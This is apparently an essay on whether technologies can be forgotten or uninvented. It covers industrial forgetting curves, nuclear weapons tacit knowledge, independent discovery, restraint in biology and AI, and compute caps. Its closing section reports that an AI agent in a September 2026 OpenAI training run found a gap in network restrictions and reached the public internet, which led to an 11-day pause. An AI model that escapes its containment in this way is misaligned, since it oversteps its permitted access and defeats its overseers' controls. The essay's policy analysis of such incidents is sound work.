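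Some falling costs have little to do with practice. In the survey *Learning by Doing*, Thompson (2010) concludes that long-term productivity growth generally involves something other than the passive accumulation of experience. If a shipyard's costs fell because it bought better cranes, it would still have the cranes after a year without orders. An estimate that attributes all the improvement to experience would therefore overstate how much of it a break in production can destroy.

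Much of what workers learn may also be kept outside their heads. In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) found that workers at a car assembly plant were important in acquiring new knowledge but did not retain most of it themselves. They connect this with the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity. Such a plant could lose many workers and keep most of what they had learnt.

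Benkard doubts that forgetting is important in every industry. By the time he wrote, researchers had found it only in industries that relied heavily on labour and on learning by individual workers, and that had fairly high turnover. In chemical processing, by contrast, learning comes mainly from engineers who fine-tune the process, and they can write down many of the settings. This may partly explain why somebody could apparently resume making CFC-11 within a few years of the ban, though the emissions records do not show what restarting cost.

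### The price of starting again

Benkard's equations can give a rough idea of the cost of a complete stop. Suppose that a firm has been making the same number of planes each month for years, stops, and then immediately returns to its old rate. With his estimates of 0.96 for $\delta$ and 0.63 for $b$, labour per plane compares with its level before the stop as follows:

| Length of stop | At the restart | One year later | Three years later |
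|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.36 times | 1.19 times | 1.06 times |
| 2 years | 1.85 times | 1.36 times | 1.10 times |
| 5 years | 4.68 times | 1.68 times | 1.16 times |

A firm that loses 39 percent of its experience in a year therefore needs 36 percent more labour for the next plane, and most of that increase disappears within three years. Recovery after five years would take longer than the table implies, because a firm that needs almost five times as much labour per plane could hardly return to full production at once.

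The equations give absurd results if production stops for long enough. The Lockheed plane that took the least labour needed a sixth as much as the first. If production had stopped completely at that point, the equations imply that the next plane would have needed as much labour as the first after a little less than six years, and more after that. But a firm that still has the design, the tools and a finished plane to examine should not do worse than it did the first time. The cost of the first effort is therefore a sensible upper limit on the cost of restarting. Restarting may cost much less, since the firm doesn't have to repeat the original research or find out whether the plane will fly.

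Lower output also reduces experience, even if production never stops. In Benkard's equation, a firm that permanently halves its output eventually has half as much experience and needs about 55 percent more labour per plane. A cap on production would therefore leave an industry less skilled than it would otherwise be, but still able to make the product.

### A smaller stock or a bill for relearning

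A modeller who wants to include forgetting has two quite different ways to do it. One is to let the knowledge stock shrink, by subtracting the forgetting term $fA$ that Romer's equation lacks. If the stock shrinks for long enough, the technology effectively disappears, and anyone who wants it has to discover it again. The alternative is to leave $A$ as it is but charge people for using knowledge they have neglected. After $t$ years without practice, the charge might be

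$$C(t) = C_{\max}\left(1-e^{-ft}\right)$$

where $C_{\max}$ is at most what the first effort cost. People who will pay this, and wait while workers relearn the job, can have the technology back.

The industrial evidence fits the relearning cost better than an outright loss of ability. Lockheed's workers could still build the L-1011, but they needed more hours to do it. Even the pizza stores, which had by far the highest forgetting rate, kept selling pizza.

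However, researchers who study firms that stay in business are bound to find that those firms can still make their products. Their data cannot rule out a complete loss of know-how after forty years, when everyone who did the work has retired and some of the suppliers have closed. The ancient and medieval losses that Aiyar and colleagues describe took at least that long. For a modern product with a complete written design and surviving examples, a limited relearning cost still seems the more reasonable assumption, at least for breaks in production of up to about a decade.

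The choice makes a large difference to the value of a halt. In the earlier survival calculation, a forgetting rate of 0.8 percent a year made a halt permanently safer than pressing on, and 4 percent a month is far higher. If the hazard faded as fast as Lockheed's experience, the total risk after a halt would be only about 0.4 percent, however long the halt lasted. But an industrial forgetting rate doesn't belong in that calculation, because the danger need not fall in proportion to experience. Needing 36 percent more labour might deter a company with a small profit margin, but it would hardly deter a government that badly wanted a weapon.

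With a relearning cost, a halt removes only the danger posed by people who won't pay to start again. Suppose ten groups each account for a tenth of the 0.2 percent annual hazard in the earlier illustration, and three of them would pay even the maximum cost. Once everyone is out of practice, the hazard falls to 0.06 percent a year and stays there. The halt would then take about 400 years to accumulate as much risk as continuing development, compared with 125 years if nobody lost any skill. That is a considerable benefit, but catastrophe is still certain eventually unless something else changes.

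Relearning also takes time, during which other people may notice it. If a group needs two years to rebuild a production line, inspectors have that long to find it. The delay helps only if governments are looking and can act on what they find, so forgetting makes controls on use more effective but can't replace them.

Society bears the same burden if the halt turns out to be a mistake. In the example of a one-year stop, the firm needs on average about 16 percent more labour per plane over the three years after it restarts. A cap imposed before an industry grows avoids most of this, because few people have experience to lose yet. This modestly favours Koh and Sanguanmoo's early limits over an unexpected pause later.

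Governments and firms may be able to change the forgetting rate. Benkard suggests that a firm could keep workers on when it has little for them to do, or arrange to rehire them later. A government unsure whether a technology is dangerous might pay a small team to stay in practice during a halt. This would make it cheaper to resume if the technology proves safe, but also easier for a later government to resume if it proves dangerous.

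## Whether nuclear weapons can be uninvented

Shipyards and aircraft factories may be a poor guide to nuclear weapons. Governments will pay far more to recover the ability to build a bomb than an airliner, but only a few dozen people in a country may know how to design a bomb. Koh and Sanguanmoo give nuclear weapons as an example of something we will always know how to build, and sociologists and historians have studied whether that is true.

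### Schell's bomb in the mind

Many people think nuclear disarmament is impossible because the knowledge of how to build the weapons will always exist. One group of American defence scholars compared the discovery of nuclear weapons to the discovery of fire and concluded that "the atomic fire cannot be extinguished."

The American writer Jonathan Schell agreed that the knowledge was permanent but campaigned for abolition anyway. In a 2007 interview, History News Network's *Jonathan Schell*, he said that the "bomb in the mind will be there forever", even if countries got rid of the hardware. He thought that about 50 countries could build nuclear weapons, so those without them had made a political decision not to have them. He concluded that only political agreement could solve the problem, and that military force was useless against knowledge that anyone could acquire.

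In *The Abolition* (1984), Schell made the permanence of knowledge part of his plan for an agreement to abolish nuclear weapons. If every country could rebuild its weapons, a country that broke the agreement would gain little because others would soon rebuild theirs. A review in The New York Review of Books quotes him as relying on each nation's knowledge that a breakdown "would be to no one's advantage", and objects that he does not explain how to reach the agreement. McFarlane (1984), in a review also titled *The Abolition*, objects that the plan still depends on deterrence.

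Schell's plan allows countries to lose their skills over time, but requires them to do so at similar rates. Suppose two countries each need five years to rebuild their weapons. If one starts secretly and the other notices after two years and starts too, the first has a monopoly for two years. If the second country has let its skills lapse and needs eight years to rebuild, the monopoly lasts five years.

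Schell still held in his later work *The Power of Abolition* that countries' latent ability to make nuclear weapons "can never be entirely erased". He wanted them to keep taking steps "below zero" after dismantling the last weapon, to strengthen the agreement.

### What designers cannot write down

MacKenzie and Spinardi think Schell's premise is mostly wrong. In their 1995 article (reprinted almost unchanged in MacKenzie's 1996 book *Knowing Machines*), they argue that bomb designers depend on tacit knowledge as well as explicit knowledge. They think the tacit knowledge might disappear if nobody designed or made nuclear weapons for about two generations.

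Their argument starts with Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the first atomic bombs. When it opened in 1943, physicists already understood the basic idea, and some expected the rest to be easy. Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, had thought about six people could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan called for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

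MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories, mostly at Los Alamos and at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, about unclassified matters only. The designers did not think that their computer programs, by then up to a million lines long, had made their knowledge explicit. One said that the programs accounted for 95 percent of the physics at best, and sometimes only 50 percent. Designers considered a prediction pretty good if the explosion was within 25 percent of the predicted size.

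Designers needed judgement about which parts of a program to trust and which small changes to a weapon mattered. They acquired it by working with experienced colleagues and comparing predictions with test results. A newcomer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One designer tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook but could not. Estimates of the number of good designers in the United States in the late 1980s ranged from about 50 to 70.

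Manufacturing required judgement too. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers received 150 to 200 enquiries a month per weapon system about whether a nick or scratch on a part was serious. Factory workers also learned to fill gaps in the written specifications, which had never been complete enough to guarantee an identical product.

The designers had a motive to exaggerate the importance of judgement. Many opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and they could argue that without tests nobody would acquire the necessary judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that its importance was not denied by the minority of laboratory staff who supported a ban, or by the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. This reply is fairly good, but nearly all of the designers had worked on sophisticated weapons with little margin for error, and MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that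 judgement may matter less for simple ones.

### Copying the first bomb

The Soviet Union and Britain both tried to copy the American bomb from a full description. If explicit knowledge were enough, they should have been able to do so faster than the Americans invented it.

Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, supplied a detailed description of the bomb that the Americans dropped on Nagasaki. Stalin gave the Soviet bomb project enormous priority, and it succeeded after four years. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, at first had to justify asking for 70 people but ended up needing many times that number. He later recalled that the information from Fuchs had not substantially reduced the experimental work, and that his colleagues had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments.

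Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos. They had to leave their written records behind, but they helped to compile a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating most of the American work. In 1944, planners had expected a British atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 staff. By 1952, the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons. The team changed the design twice, so the British bomb was not a copy of the American one.

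The dates that MacKenzie and Spinardi collected, some of them approximate, give the following durations:

| Country | Start | First explosion or weapon | Years | Close contact with an earlier design team | Tried to copy an earlier bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No sign of it |
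| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No sign of it |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Unclear | Unclear |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | Unclear | Unclear |

These durations do not measure tacit knowledge directly. Every country in the table had to produce its own nuclear material, which usually took far more money and labour than designing the weapon. Some also had fewer resources than the United States or were in less of a hurry. For these reasons, MacKenzie and Spinardi refuse to estimate how long it takes to design a bomb.

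In the best-documented nuclear weapons programmes, people struggled mainly with practical engineering, even when they understood the physics. American officials said that China gave Pakistan a complete, tested design, and that Pakistan still needed several years to master it. One reportedly said that having a "cookbook design doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try." Iraq bought much of the equipment it wanted from Western companies, but it still had no bomb when the Gulf War ended its programme in 1991, after some fifteen years. An Israeli air raid had set the programme back in 1981, but the programme's greatest weakness was a lack of skilled people.

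Even so, later teams knew that a bomb was possible and which general approaches had worked, so they could avoid funding several at once. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish, every country's first test succeeded. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made that step faster than the Americans had. This record suggests that rebuilding a lost capability would be slow, but that a determined government would probably succeed.

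MacKenzie and Spinardi write in their abstract that nuclear weapons would be uninvented "in an important (though qualified) sense" if design stopped and no new generation learned the skills. Anyone who wanted the weapons again would have to reinvent them to some extent and could not simply copy them. Besides the knowledge that a bomb is possible, they give two reasons not to exaggerate the difficulty. Engineers can learn some of the skills in civil nuclear power or conventional weapons work, and a country might settle for a much cruder weapon than earlier programmes aimed at.

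### A design from open sources

The Nth Country Experiment, which Livermore ran from 1964 to 1967, seems to favour the opposite view. According to declassified records quoted in Nautilus, its aim was to find out whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could produce a credible design using only unclassified information. The laboratory chose three young physicists because they knew nothing about the subject, and it judged their design credible.

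This is good evidence that explicit knowledge can take competent physicists as far as a design on paper. The physicists in the experiment had no experienced designer to learn from and took about as long as the Manhattan Project, with a tiny fraction of its staff. If every weapons designer retired tomorrow, their successors could probably reach the same point from published sources, and more easily now that computers are much better.

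But the physicists did not have to build anything, obtain nuclear material, run a factory or set off an explosion. When they wanted an experiment, they described it and the laboratory supplied the result, so they avoided the practical work in which tacit knowledge matters most. Experienced weapons scientists also judged the finished design. A country starting again would have no such judges and would have to test its design to be sure that it worked.

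A country needs more than a design to build a nuclear weapon. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, also lists nuclear material, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, and institutions that can manage a large construction project. The experiment is therefore compatible with MacKenzie and Spinardi's account, since the programmes they studied lost most of their time turning a design into a device.

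The result is more worrying if somebody could get nuclear material without producing it. In the 1970s, Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued that a small group with such material could make a crude weapon fairly easily. He later co-authored a more cautious analysis, arguing that the group would need people with experience in several fields and might still run into substantial problems. MacKenzie and Spinardi know of nobody who has tried, but they do not rule it out.

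### What happened when testing stopped

No large nuclear power has disarmed, but the United States stopped nuclear tests in 1992, and the consequences give some idea of how quickly a weapons establishment loses skills it no longer practises.

During an earlier three-year pause in testing, which began in 1958, designers came to trust their computer programs more, especially as some of the senior staff left. When testing resumed, one test showed that they had severely underestimated the effects of ageing on some weapons. They had become less reliable judges of their own work without noticing. At Lockheed, by contrast, rising labour costs showed managers that something was wrong.

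After testing stopped in 1992, the laboratories turned to simulations and to experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who studied weapons scientists, describes older designers training newcomers to look after weapons that they could not test. Even a new epoxy in an ageing weapon could make a design team nervous. The older designers cannot train newcomers for much longer. Someone who started at 27 in 1982, ten years before testing stopped, would be 71 in 2026.

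The United States also tried to keep its ability to resume testing. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, reports that a 1993 presidential directive required the government to be able to conduct an underground test within two to three years. Staff ran exercises, and the test site kept a list of retirees it could call on. In 2017, the Department of Energy planned on needing 6 to 10 months for a simple test, 2 to 3 years for one with full instruments, and 5 years for a test to develop a new capability.

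Some specialists doubt that the US government could prepare a nuclear test as quickly as it estimates. A 2021 report from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory noted that the test teams had dispersed long ago and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse. It quoted John Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos, who thought that the testing process would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed." People who want more money for test preparations have a reason to describe them as poor, just as weapons designers had a reason to stress their own judgement. But the estimates are at least consistent with a gradual loss of skill, since even the government expects to need months for a simple test with simplified procedures.

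### Fogbank

The best-documented American case of relearning is that of a classified material code-named Fogbank. The United States made it for a submarine-launched warhead, the W76, until the end of the 1980s and needed more when it refurbished the warheads in the 2000s. By then the original production facility was gone. According to a 2009 Government Accountability Office report, officials had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

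The government built a new facility, but its engineers repeatedly failed to make acceptable material. They succeeded in 2008, about two decades after production had stopped. The audit office put the cost of dealing with the production problems at $69 million, and the first refurbished warhead was about a year late.

Retired workers could not have solved the whole problem. Los Alamos later explained that the original process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, and that the modern process removed this impurity. Nobody had known that the impurity mattered, so even a perfect record of what the original workers knew would have omitted something essential. A country that archived its weapons knowledge could not be sure that it had preserved enough.

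The $69 million and the year's delay were small by the standards of a nuclear weapons programme. The engineers also had advantages that a disarmed country would lack, including a working weapons establishment and old samples to compare with the new material. Fogbank supports the idea that neglected knowledge takes money and time to relearn, but it gives only a limited idea of how much a country would need to relearn hundreds of such processes at once, with nobody in practice at any of them.

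### Taking a weapons complex apart

Ritchie applies MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument to a whole weapons establishment, which he describes as a system of materials, skills, institutions and meanings. Meanings include what people think the weapons are for and whether they regard them as legitimate. Governments have to hold the system together by paying for factories, recruiting staff and persuading politicians that the weapons are worth having, and it starts to break down if they stop.

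He does not claim that disarmament could ever be completely irreversible, since a state determined to rebuild regardless of time, difficulty and cost will probably manage it. But some forms of disarmament are harder to reverse than others. A country that takes its warheads apart and stores the pieces can easily rebuild them. Rebuilding would be much harder if the country had also closed the factories, let the skills lapse and disbanded the organisations, and if its citizens had come to see nuclear weapons as they now see chemical ones. Having civil nuclear power and nuclear-powered submarines would make it easier.

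Ritchie borrows an example from MacKenzie to show what uninvention might mean. The example is a world without car factories, petrol or roads, where nobody alive has ever driven and people are happy with some other form of transport. Libraries might still have books on motor mechanics, but in a sense people there would have uninvented the car.

His main evidence is that the American weapons complex deteriorated after the Cold War, although nobody had decided to disarm. Senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons, and ambitious officers avoided nuclear careers. The laboratories had trouble recruiting and keeping staff. Environmental and safety problems closed important plants, including Rocky Flats in Colorado, and officials estimated that moving its work elsewhere would take at least twelve years.

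The government then reversed much of the decline by spending heavily on new facilities and on a programme to maintain the warheads without testing. Ritchie cites Benjamin Sims, of Los Alamos, and Christopher Henke, who call this process "sociotechnical repair". The laboratories had to restore equipment and institutions, and to convince people that simulation could replace testing.

Ritchie takes the episode as a sign that a disarmed country could not keep itself permanently ready to rebuild, because it would be even less willing to pay. This seems plausible for a country that feels safe, but less convincing for one that distrusts its neighbours, which might go on paying as the United States did. The American case shows that a weapons complex decays without attention, but that a rich government can stop the decay when it wants to. Ritchie acknowledges that his analysis is speculative, since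 no established nuclear power has disarmed.

People can also take their skills elsewhere. When the Soviet Union collapsed, American officials feared that its weapons scientists would work for other countries, so the United States helped pay for civilian work for them, including through science centres in Moscow and Kyiv.

### South Africa

South Africa comes closest to having uninvented nuclear weapons, since it is the only country to have built its own and then given them up. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in March 1993 that the country had made six bombs and had since dismantled them. It had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons in 1991, and international inspectors then checked its account. The government also destroyed the design documents.

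South Africa has not rebuilt its nuclear weapons in the more than thirty years since it dismantled them. This is evidence that the knowledge has gone unused, but we cannot tell from it how much anyone has forgotten. The government gave up the bombs as the Cold War and apartheid were ending and its reasons for having them were disappearing. No later government is known to have tried to rebuild them and failed.

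South Africa would also have had a head start if it had decided to rebuild its weapons. It kept its highly enriched uranium, under international inspection, and its civil nuclear industry. Earlier foreign cooperation on nuclear power had made its engineers more competent, though it had not directly helped the weapons programme. Of Ritchie's four elements, the country dismantled the institutions and changed the meaning of the weapons, but kept some of the most important materials and skills.

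The programme was small, and MacKenzie and Spinardi say it took some short cuts. This makes it a better guide than the huge American and Soviet projects to what a country with modest resources could rebuild.

### How long rebuilding might take and whether the delay helps

If nuclear weapons disappeared, the published physics and the knowledge that a bomb is possible would almost certainly survive. The skills needed to design and make reliable weapons would fade over a few decades, as the people with those skills retired and died. Advanced missile warheads would be the hardest to recover, while a simple aircraft bomb would be much easier.

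The time needed to rebuild would depend mainly on what else the country had kept. If it had nuclear material and weapon parts in storage, it might need only weeks or months, and forgetting would hardly matter. If it had to produce new material and train new people, it might need roughly three to ten years, judging by the earlier programmes. Better computers and an existing nuclear industry could shorten this, while a shortage of skilled people could lengthen it, as Iraq's experience suggests.

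Slower rebuilding gives inspectors more time. If they had a 30 percent chance each year of noticing a secret programme, they would discover a three-year programme before it finished about 66 percent of the time, and a five-year programme about 83 percent of the time. If their chance were only 5 percent a year, the figures would be 14 and 23 percent. Losing skills therefore helps more when inspections are good, which is the situation MacKenzie and Spinardi have in mind when they compare tacit knowledge to friction.

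Discovering a nuclear weapons programme does not guarantee that anyone will stop it. American intelligence followed South Africa's programme in reasonable detail, but South Africa still built its bombs.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's remark about bombs is therefore roughly right for a regulator who wants to know whether a halt would remove an existing danger. A determined state could rebuild its weapons even after its own experts had died. But "we will always know how to" is misleading if it suggests that a state could do so quickly. After a long break, it would know that a bomb was possible and could soon work out a design, but it would then probably need years to make one.

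## Whether someone else would make the discovery anyway

A country that has lost the skills to build a bomb is safer only if no other country is about to build one. Similarly, a laboratory that declines to make a dangerous discovery delays the danger only until someone else makes the discovery. If the delay is a week, the laboratory loses its lead and society gains almost nothing, but a delay of 40 years gives society decades to prepare. Much of the dispute about regulation therefore depends on how long this delay usually is.

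### How much delay one party can buy

Suppose that $n$ groups search independently for the same discovery, and that each finds it at a rate of $\lambda$ per year. The earliest discovery then comes after $1/(n\lambda)$ years on average. If one group stops searching, the expected delay is

$$\frac{1}{(n-1)\lambda}-\frac{1}{n\lambda}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)\lambda}$$

With five groups, each with a rate of 0.1 a year, the discovery takes 2 years on average. With four groups it takes 2.5 years, so a group that gives up the search delays the discovery by an average of six months. A group that has already made the discovery and keeps it secret causes an average delay of 2.5 years, the time the other four still need. Giving up the search causes only a fifth of that delay because another group would have been first four times out of five.

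The delay is also longer when the fastest group withdraws. If one of the five groups works three times as fast as each of the others, its withdrawal delays the discovery by about 13 months.

This formula's weak point is its assumption that the groups are independent, since one piece of news can make a discovery easier for all of them at once. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) gives an example. Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it quiet, and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau thought of it independently in 1934. Nobody else is known to have done so until physicists learned in January 1939 that uranium atoms could split. Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer then each saw the possibility within about a week. After the news about uranium, silence could have protected the idea only for days, rather than for years as it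 had before.

### How often people make the same discovery

In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 discoveries that two or more people had made independently, such as calculus and evolution by natural selection. The sociologist Robert Merton later argued that such multiple discoveries are the norm in science. Scerri (2015) agrees in *The discovery of the periodic table as a case of simultaneous discovery*, and counts at least six people who discovered the periodic system over a period of years.

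A list of examples can show that multiple discovery happens but not how often, because nobody compiles the matching list of discoveries that only one person made. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews studies that try to count both kinds:

| What the researchers counted | Share with an independent double | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Research projects of 1,947 academics, surveyed in 1966 | About 2.5% | Clancy's extrapolation from the 1.2% who had already been beaten to their current result |
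| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% | One unusually well-recorded field |
| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | 5.6% | Some doubles may come from the same author |
| US patents, from disputes over who invented first | 0.02% | Includes only cases that reached a formal decision |

If other people have a 2 to 3 percent chance each year of publishing a given idea, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is between 54 and 67 percent, and the average wait is roughly 40 years. At these rates, a scientist who quietly drops an ordinary idea may well delay it for decades.

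But these studies have a selection problem of their own. Once somebody publishes a result, others stop looking for it, so we never see most of the rediscoveries that would have happened. We can see some of them when wars or political divisions separate scientists. During the First World War, scientists' citations of work from the other side fell by 85 percent relative to their earlier share, and the two sides' research topics became less similar. After the Cold War, a Soviet colleague helped the American mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years. Separated scientists evidently do not always find the same things, though they may also have chosen to look for different ones.

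Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big and uncommon for the rest. This makes dangerous discoveries harder to suppress, because people are likely to hold back an idea only if they can see that it matters, and rivals can usually see that too.

### Secrecy in the atomic programmes

All five major powers of the Second World War had some kind of atomic programme, so Ord can compare what they discovered independently. The idea of a plutonium bomb was hard to contain. The Americans worked it out in May 1940 and kept it secret, but the Germans had worked it out too by July, and the British by early 1941. The Soviets learned of it only through spying, in 1943.

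Whole teams also missed other ideas that look simple in retrospect. For two years, the American programme did not consider using fast neutrons in a uranium bomb, until the British explained that slow ones would not work. Teams in three countries gave up on enriching uranium with centrifuges. After the war, small groups made the centrifuge work with fairly minor changes, and it was about 50 times as efficient as the alternatives.

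Secrecy may have helped keep Germany from learning that graphite could be used to slow neutrons in a reactor. German physicists measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it couldn't. They never discovered the mistake, and had to rely on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Szilard had persuaded Fermi not to publish the American results on graphite. But Soviet physicists published theirs in an American journal in 1940, and apparently nobody in Germany noticed. So Germany's ignorance was at least partly due to inattention rather than American secrecy.

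Szilard had less success with Joliot-Curie's team in Paris, which refused to keep its work on the chain reaction quiet. One team's publications were enough to spread the idea. The team published two papers in March and April 1939, and a week after the second, German officials held a secret meeting on fission.

Hiding research can also reveal that there is something to hide. In 1940, Soviet scientists inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb because the names of prominent physicists and chemists were disappearing from the journals. The US government later gave away information by deleting a sentence from the Smyth Report, its official account of the project, released on August 12, 1945. The report left out the hardest parts of the design, but the first edition mentioned reactor poisoning, in which by-products of the reaction absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. The government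 removed that sentence from the next edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

Ord thinks one of the most important secrets was that an atomic bomb was feasible. Before Hiroshima, a government had to commit enormous resources without knowing whether the project would take years or decades, and it would lose everything it had spent if it stopped too soon. Hiroshima removed that uncertainty, and the Soviet Union immediately expanded its programme.

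A demonstration therefore raises everyone else's rate of discovery, and the formula leaves out this effect. A leader who holds back before showing that something works gains more time than the formula implies, because rivals remain unsure whether to invest.

Far fewer groups may also be able to finish a project than have the idea. Several countries understood in principle how to make an atomic bomb, but only the United States built one during the war. At its peak, the American project employed about 125,000 people and took roughly 0.4 percent of national output. For a technology that needs an effort on this scale, $n$ may be two or three, in which case each party's restraint matters a good deal.

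### Two cases of restraint in biology

In July 1974, a group of American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Laboratories generally complied. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with safety precautions matched to the risk, but that a few experiments should still wait. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in June 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as the feared accidents did not occur. By 1982, American regulators had approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

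The moratorium lasted about seven months. It is good evidence that scientists can stop together when few laboratories have the technique and everyone expects to start again soon, but not much evidence about whether they would give up something valuable for decades.

Human germline editing, which makes genetic changes that children can inherit, is a longer test. From about 2012, the gene-editing tool CRISPR made it much easier to alter DNA. Chinese researchers reported editing non-viable human embryos in April 2015. That December, the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to use the technique to create a child until its safety was better understood and there was broad social agreement. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. Scientists in many countries condemned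 him, and a third child with edited genes had been born by the time a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019.

Somebody else did make the attempt, as a pessimist would have predicted. But nobody is known to have followed He in the next few years, although many laboratories had the equipment and skill to do so. Each edited birth puts only a few people at risk, so it was enough that nearly everyone held back. That would not be enough if a single user could cause a catastrophe.

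### Is restraint common?

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that the path of technology is not inevitable. She lists valuable technologies that people have slowed out of caution or on ethical grounds, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have also barely pursued genetic changes to people, even though such changes might make a country more competitive and there is no explicit agreement against them.

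Grace adds that useful inventions often go undeveloped for a long time even when nobody objects to them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. She infers that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people suppose.

She also doubts that AI companies or countries are in an arms race in the usual sense. In one of her games, two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI, which costs 1. If either builds, both lose 10 in a disaster with probability $p$. If there is no disaster and only one player has built, that player takes 10 from the other. If the rival holds back, building is worth $9-20p$ and holding back is worth 0. If the rival builds, building is worth $-1-10p$ and holding back is worth −10.

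If the chance of disaster is below 45 percent, each player should build regardless of what the other does. Above 90 percent, neither should ever build. In between, each does best by copying the other, so if both hold back, neither has a reason to change. Grace's example uses 50 percent, which falls in this middle range. She says the numbers are invented, but the game shows that expecting someone else to build it anyway is not always a reason to build it too.

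The best reply is that her successes mostly differ from the hardest cases. Several involve delay rather than abandonment, and others involve products that would have given their makers only a modest advantage. A state that declined to clone people, for example, did not risk losing a war. When the major powers thought an atomic bomb might decide a war, they all looked into building one. Safeguards have since limited the spread of nuclear weapons, but nine states have still acquired them.

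Her game also assumes the players agree about the danger. If one of them thinks the chance of disaster is 10 percent, it will build regardless of what anyone else does. Carlsmith makes a similar argument about AI in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, although he too thinks mutual restraint can be stable when both sides take the risk seriously.

Grace has shown that restraint is common enough to be worth trying. It is much less certain whether restraint would work among rivals who disagree about the danger and expect large gains from winning.

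### What a halt in AI leaves behind

If every AI company stopped training new models tomorrow, its researchers would still know their methods, and anyone could still read their published papers. Model weights, the numbers set during training, would also survive, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers could run the model. Having the weights is more like having a finished bomb than a blueprint for one, because whoever downloads them does not need to learn how the model was built.

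In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its first openly downloadable language model in years. According to Liberal.gr's *OpenAI*, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave as a reason for caution that OpenAI could not take the weights back once it had released them. On the day he announced the delay, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. OpenAI could not keep capable open models from existing by withholding its own.

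A government could instead limit new training by capping the computing power anyone may use. Chips are easier to control than ideas, because only a few companies make the most advanced ones and large data centres are hard to hide. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less computation. Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, based on language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

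At that rate, a fixed cap allows nearly three times as much effective computation after one year and eight times as much after two. The table extends Carlsmith's calculation to both ends of the interval. The last two columns show how soon a secret project could match a leader that had paused completely.

| Needed computation halves every | Yearly cut that keeps the cap equally strict | Project with 10% of the leader's computing power | Project with 1% |
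|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 81% | 1.4 years | 2.8 years |
| 8 months | 65% | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 14 months | 45% | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |

A regulator who wanted to hold AI at a constant level would therefore have to keep lowering the limit on computation. This makes the speed limits of Koh and Sanguanmoo harder to put into practice, since those limits apply to the level of the technology itself.

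The true rate during a pause could be lower or higher. AI researchers need a lot of computing power for experiments, so a cap would also slow their search for better methods. But AI systems now do part of this research. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports on how this is speeding up work at OpenAI. An estimate that ends in 2023 cannot reflect this change.

### Eleven days without training

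OpenAI's pause in September 2026 shows how little a short halt affects knowledge. On September 20, an AI agent in a training run found a gap in the company's network restrictions and reached the public internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that the company stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed on October 1, after testing and repairing its defences.

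OpenAI decided not to resume training the model that had reached the internet, so it gave up one product. But it kept the staff, code and methods that had produced that model and could use them to train another. Even if a research team lost its skills as fast as Lockheed lost its experience in building airliners, it would lose only about 1.5 percent of them in 11 days. By stopping, the company also gained new knowledge about containing its models.

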